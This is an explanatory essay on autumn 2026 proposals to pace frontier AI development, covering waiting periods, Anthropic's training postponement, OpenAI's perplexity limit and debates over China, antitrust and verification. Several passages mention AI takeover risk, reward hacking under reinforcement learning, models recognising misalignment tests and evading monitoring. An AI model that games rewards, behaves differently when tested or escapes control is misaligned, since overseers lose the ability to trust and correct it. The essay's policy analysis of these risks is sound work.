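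Forethought estimated how good the future would be if AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that AI does not take over. It rated the 2035 future 30 to 50 percent better than the 2027 one and 55 to 90 percent better than the 2045 one. If the 2035 future is worth 100, the 2027 future is worth roughly 72 and the 2045 future roughly 59.

A longer wait is therefore not always better on these estimates. The main drawback of 2027 is a greater risk that a few people seize extreme power. By 2035, governments would have had time to adjust to AI, and researchers would understand the problems better. By 2045, however, China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and Forethought thinks the future would be worse if more of it were under authoritarian control. The world would also have spent more years exposed to engineered pandemics and wars between great powers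 without superintelligent AI to help prevent them.

These figures leave out the chance of an AI takeover, which Forethought expects to be lower on longer timelines. Suppose society has a 60 percent chance of avoiding a takeover if AI research is automated in 2027, and an 80 percent chance if it is automated in 2045. The 2027 future is then worth 43 and the 2045 future 47, which reverses their order.

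Forethought describes the work as a rough note and has limited confidence in it. The note also supports deliberate delay less than it seems to. AI that is hard to build will probably arrive late and take off slowly, but a government that delays AI does not make it harder to build. Delay would give society more years to prepare, but not necessarily a slower takeoff, and there might still be an overhang at the end.

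### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in autumn 2026

None of the autumn proposals would delay general AI by close to eight years. In a September essay responding to the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast.

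Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon followed. In the same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says the pause set it back against competitors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess a model's risks, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that regulators could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. The proposal would also slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend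 the wait.

Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each model lets it build the next in two-thirds of the time. Successive models then take 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 months, so the company finishes five in under 16 months. If it had to wait three months before using each model to build the next, and did nothing in the meantime, the fifth would arrive a year later. In practice it would keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter. But a fixed wait does not shrink as AI gets better at research, so by the fifth model it would last more than twice as long as building the model.

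Anthropic adopted a weaker version as an experiment. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. La Nación reports that the company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

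### How much time does this buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
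| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week postponement does much less, delaying the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. This is probably a small overhang effect. Anthropic's other research continues, so when pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have discovered since November and recover most of the lost time.

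Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reasonably describes Anthropic's commercial risk, but the public gains much less time, around 6 percent of the six weeks on Lifland's estimate. The waiting periods gain the public far more time because they act on research itself, and do so again with every new model. Even so, the legal version would give society months, while Amodei hoped for a year or two.

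### Can one number set the limit?

OpenAI's November proposal would limit how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, instead of how quickly AI is put to work. The company argued that an AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. At the first limit, the main test of a developer's safeguards would be whether people can still monitor the model.

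Such a scheme needs a common measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

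log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

Researchers also call this quantity the loss, and lower is better. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 percent, its log-perplexity would be 1.03. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options.

OpenAI published its figures, measured on its own internal code. The last column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

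| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look tiny compared with the changes in what the models could do. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which value. But perplexity stays useful as models improve, whereas ordinary benchmarks keep becoming too easy. It also measures progress the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment research would keep up. He wants developers to agree on a perplexity value that none of them will pass until they reach a specific monitoring milestone, such as a successor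 to reading a model's written reasoning.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining, so it misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index.

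| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the measure probably tracks progress better now than it did before.

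Kaplan also expects companies to game any limit based on loss. For instance, a developer could exclude the kind of text used in the test from its training data. Even an honest developer would have reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have lately scored slightly better than its smaller ones on automated tests for misalignment, although Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise such tests.

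Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining and that companies measure it on different data, and he had proposed using it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's figures therefore rule out a limit based on loss alone, which neither company wants. The remaining disagreement is about how much loss should count. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a new model helps build its successor.

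### Rivals, China and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was postponing its training run. OpenAI took the same risk with its September pause. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore want rules that bind everyone.

The companies may not be free to write such rules themselves, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and agreeing to train models more slowly could violate it. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that made every company wait 60 days would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to make an agreement with each other.

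Amodei opposes a pause partly because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room to slow down than people assume. Chinese models trail by six or seven months. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself ought to put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up much of the difference by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and by copying methods that others have already paid to test. They would therefore have less to copy if American progress slowed.

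ChinaTalk distinguishes slowing AI development from delaying the release of finished models. Limits on computing or on the use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead kept building at full speed but held finished models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from older models, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. Delaying releases is easier to reconcile with competition, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories. It would help defenders against cyberattacks but do little about a system that escapes its developer's control.

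How large a lead the United States needs depends on how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If so, a 13-month lead would be too short even if Chinese companies could copy nothing, and the two countries would have to reach an agreement. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, they would jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Cooperation has so far been much more limited. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

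### Who would check?

Outsiders have no way to confirm that Anthropic's delay happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Five weeks later, after the shares had begun trading, the company presented the delay as a safety measure. The developer accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. The 14-day wait is harder to verify, since the company decides which research counts as safety work.

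Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. Anthropic has said six METR staff will have employee-like access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But that access is at the company's discretion, and Anthropic has already removed the most important evidence from one METR report. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have given evaluators less than they promised, partly because real access would expose trade secrets.

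Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to prefer Amodei's legal measures to his voluntary ones, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

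### Too little or too much?

Several safety researchers think pacing falls far short of what the danger requires. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His definition of slow takeoff allowed for years of warning, but Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano considers an AI takeover within six to twelve months possible.

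Critics on the other side worry more about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier companies to protect the firms that can afford the most lawyers. That objection is stronger against licences and case-by-case approvals than against a fixed waiting period, which leaves officials little to decide. But Amodei's version lets an agency extend the wait, so the objection still applies.

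Slowing AI development also delays its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Slowing only the newest models would delay fewer benefits, because hospitals and firms have yet to make full use of the existing ones. Semafor argues that current AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today.

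In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, try to limit the downsides of slowing AI development. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that clumsy regulation could do. They want the government to define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed this threshold would face incentives to move staff and computing from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Most of the 23 recommendations are preparations, such as improving government expertise and developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. They want this work to begin now, because without it their preferred form of pacing would be impossible when it was needed.
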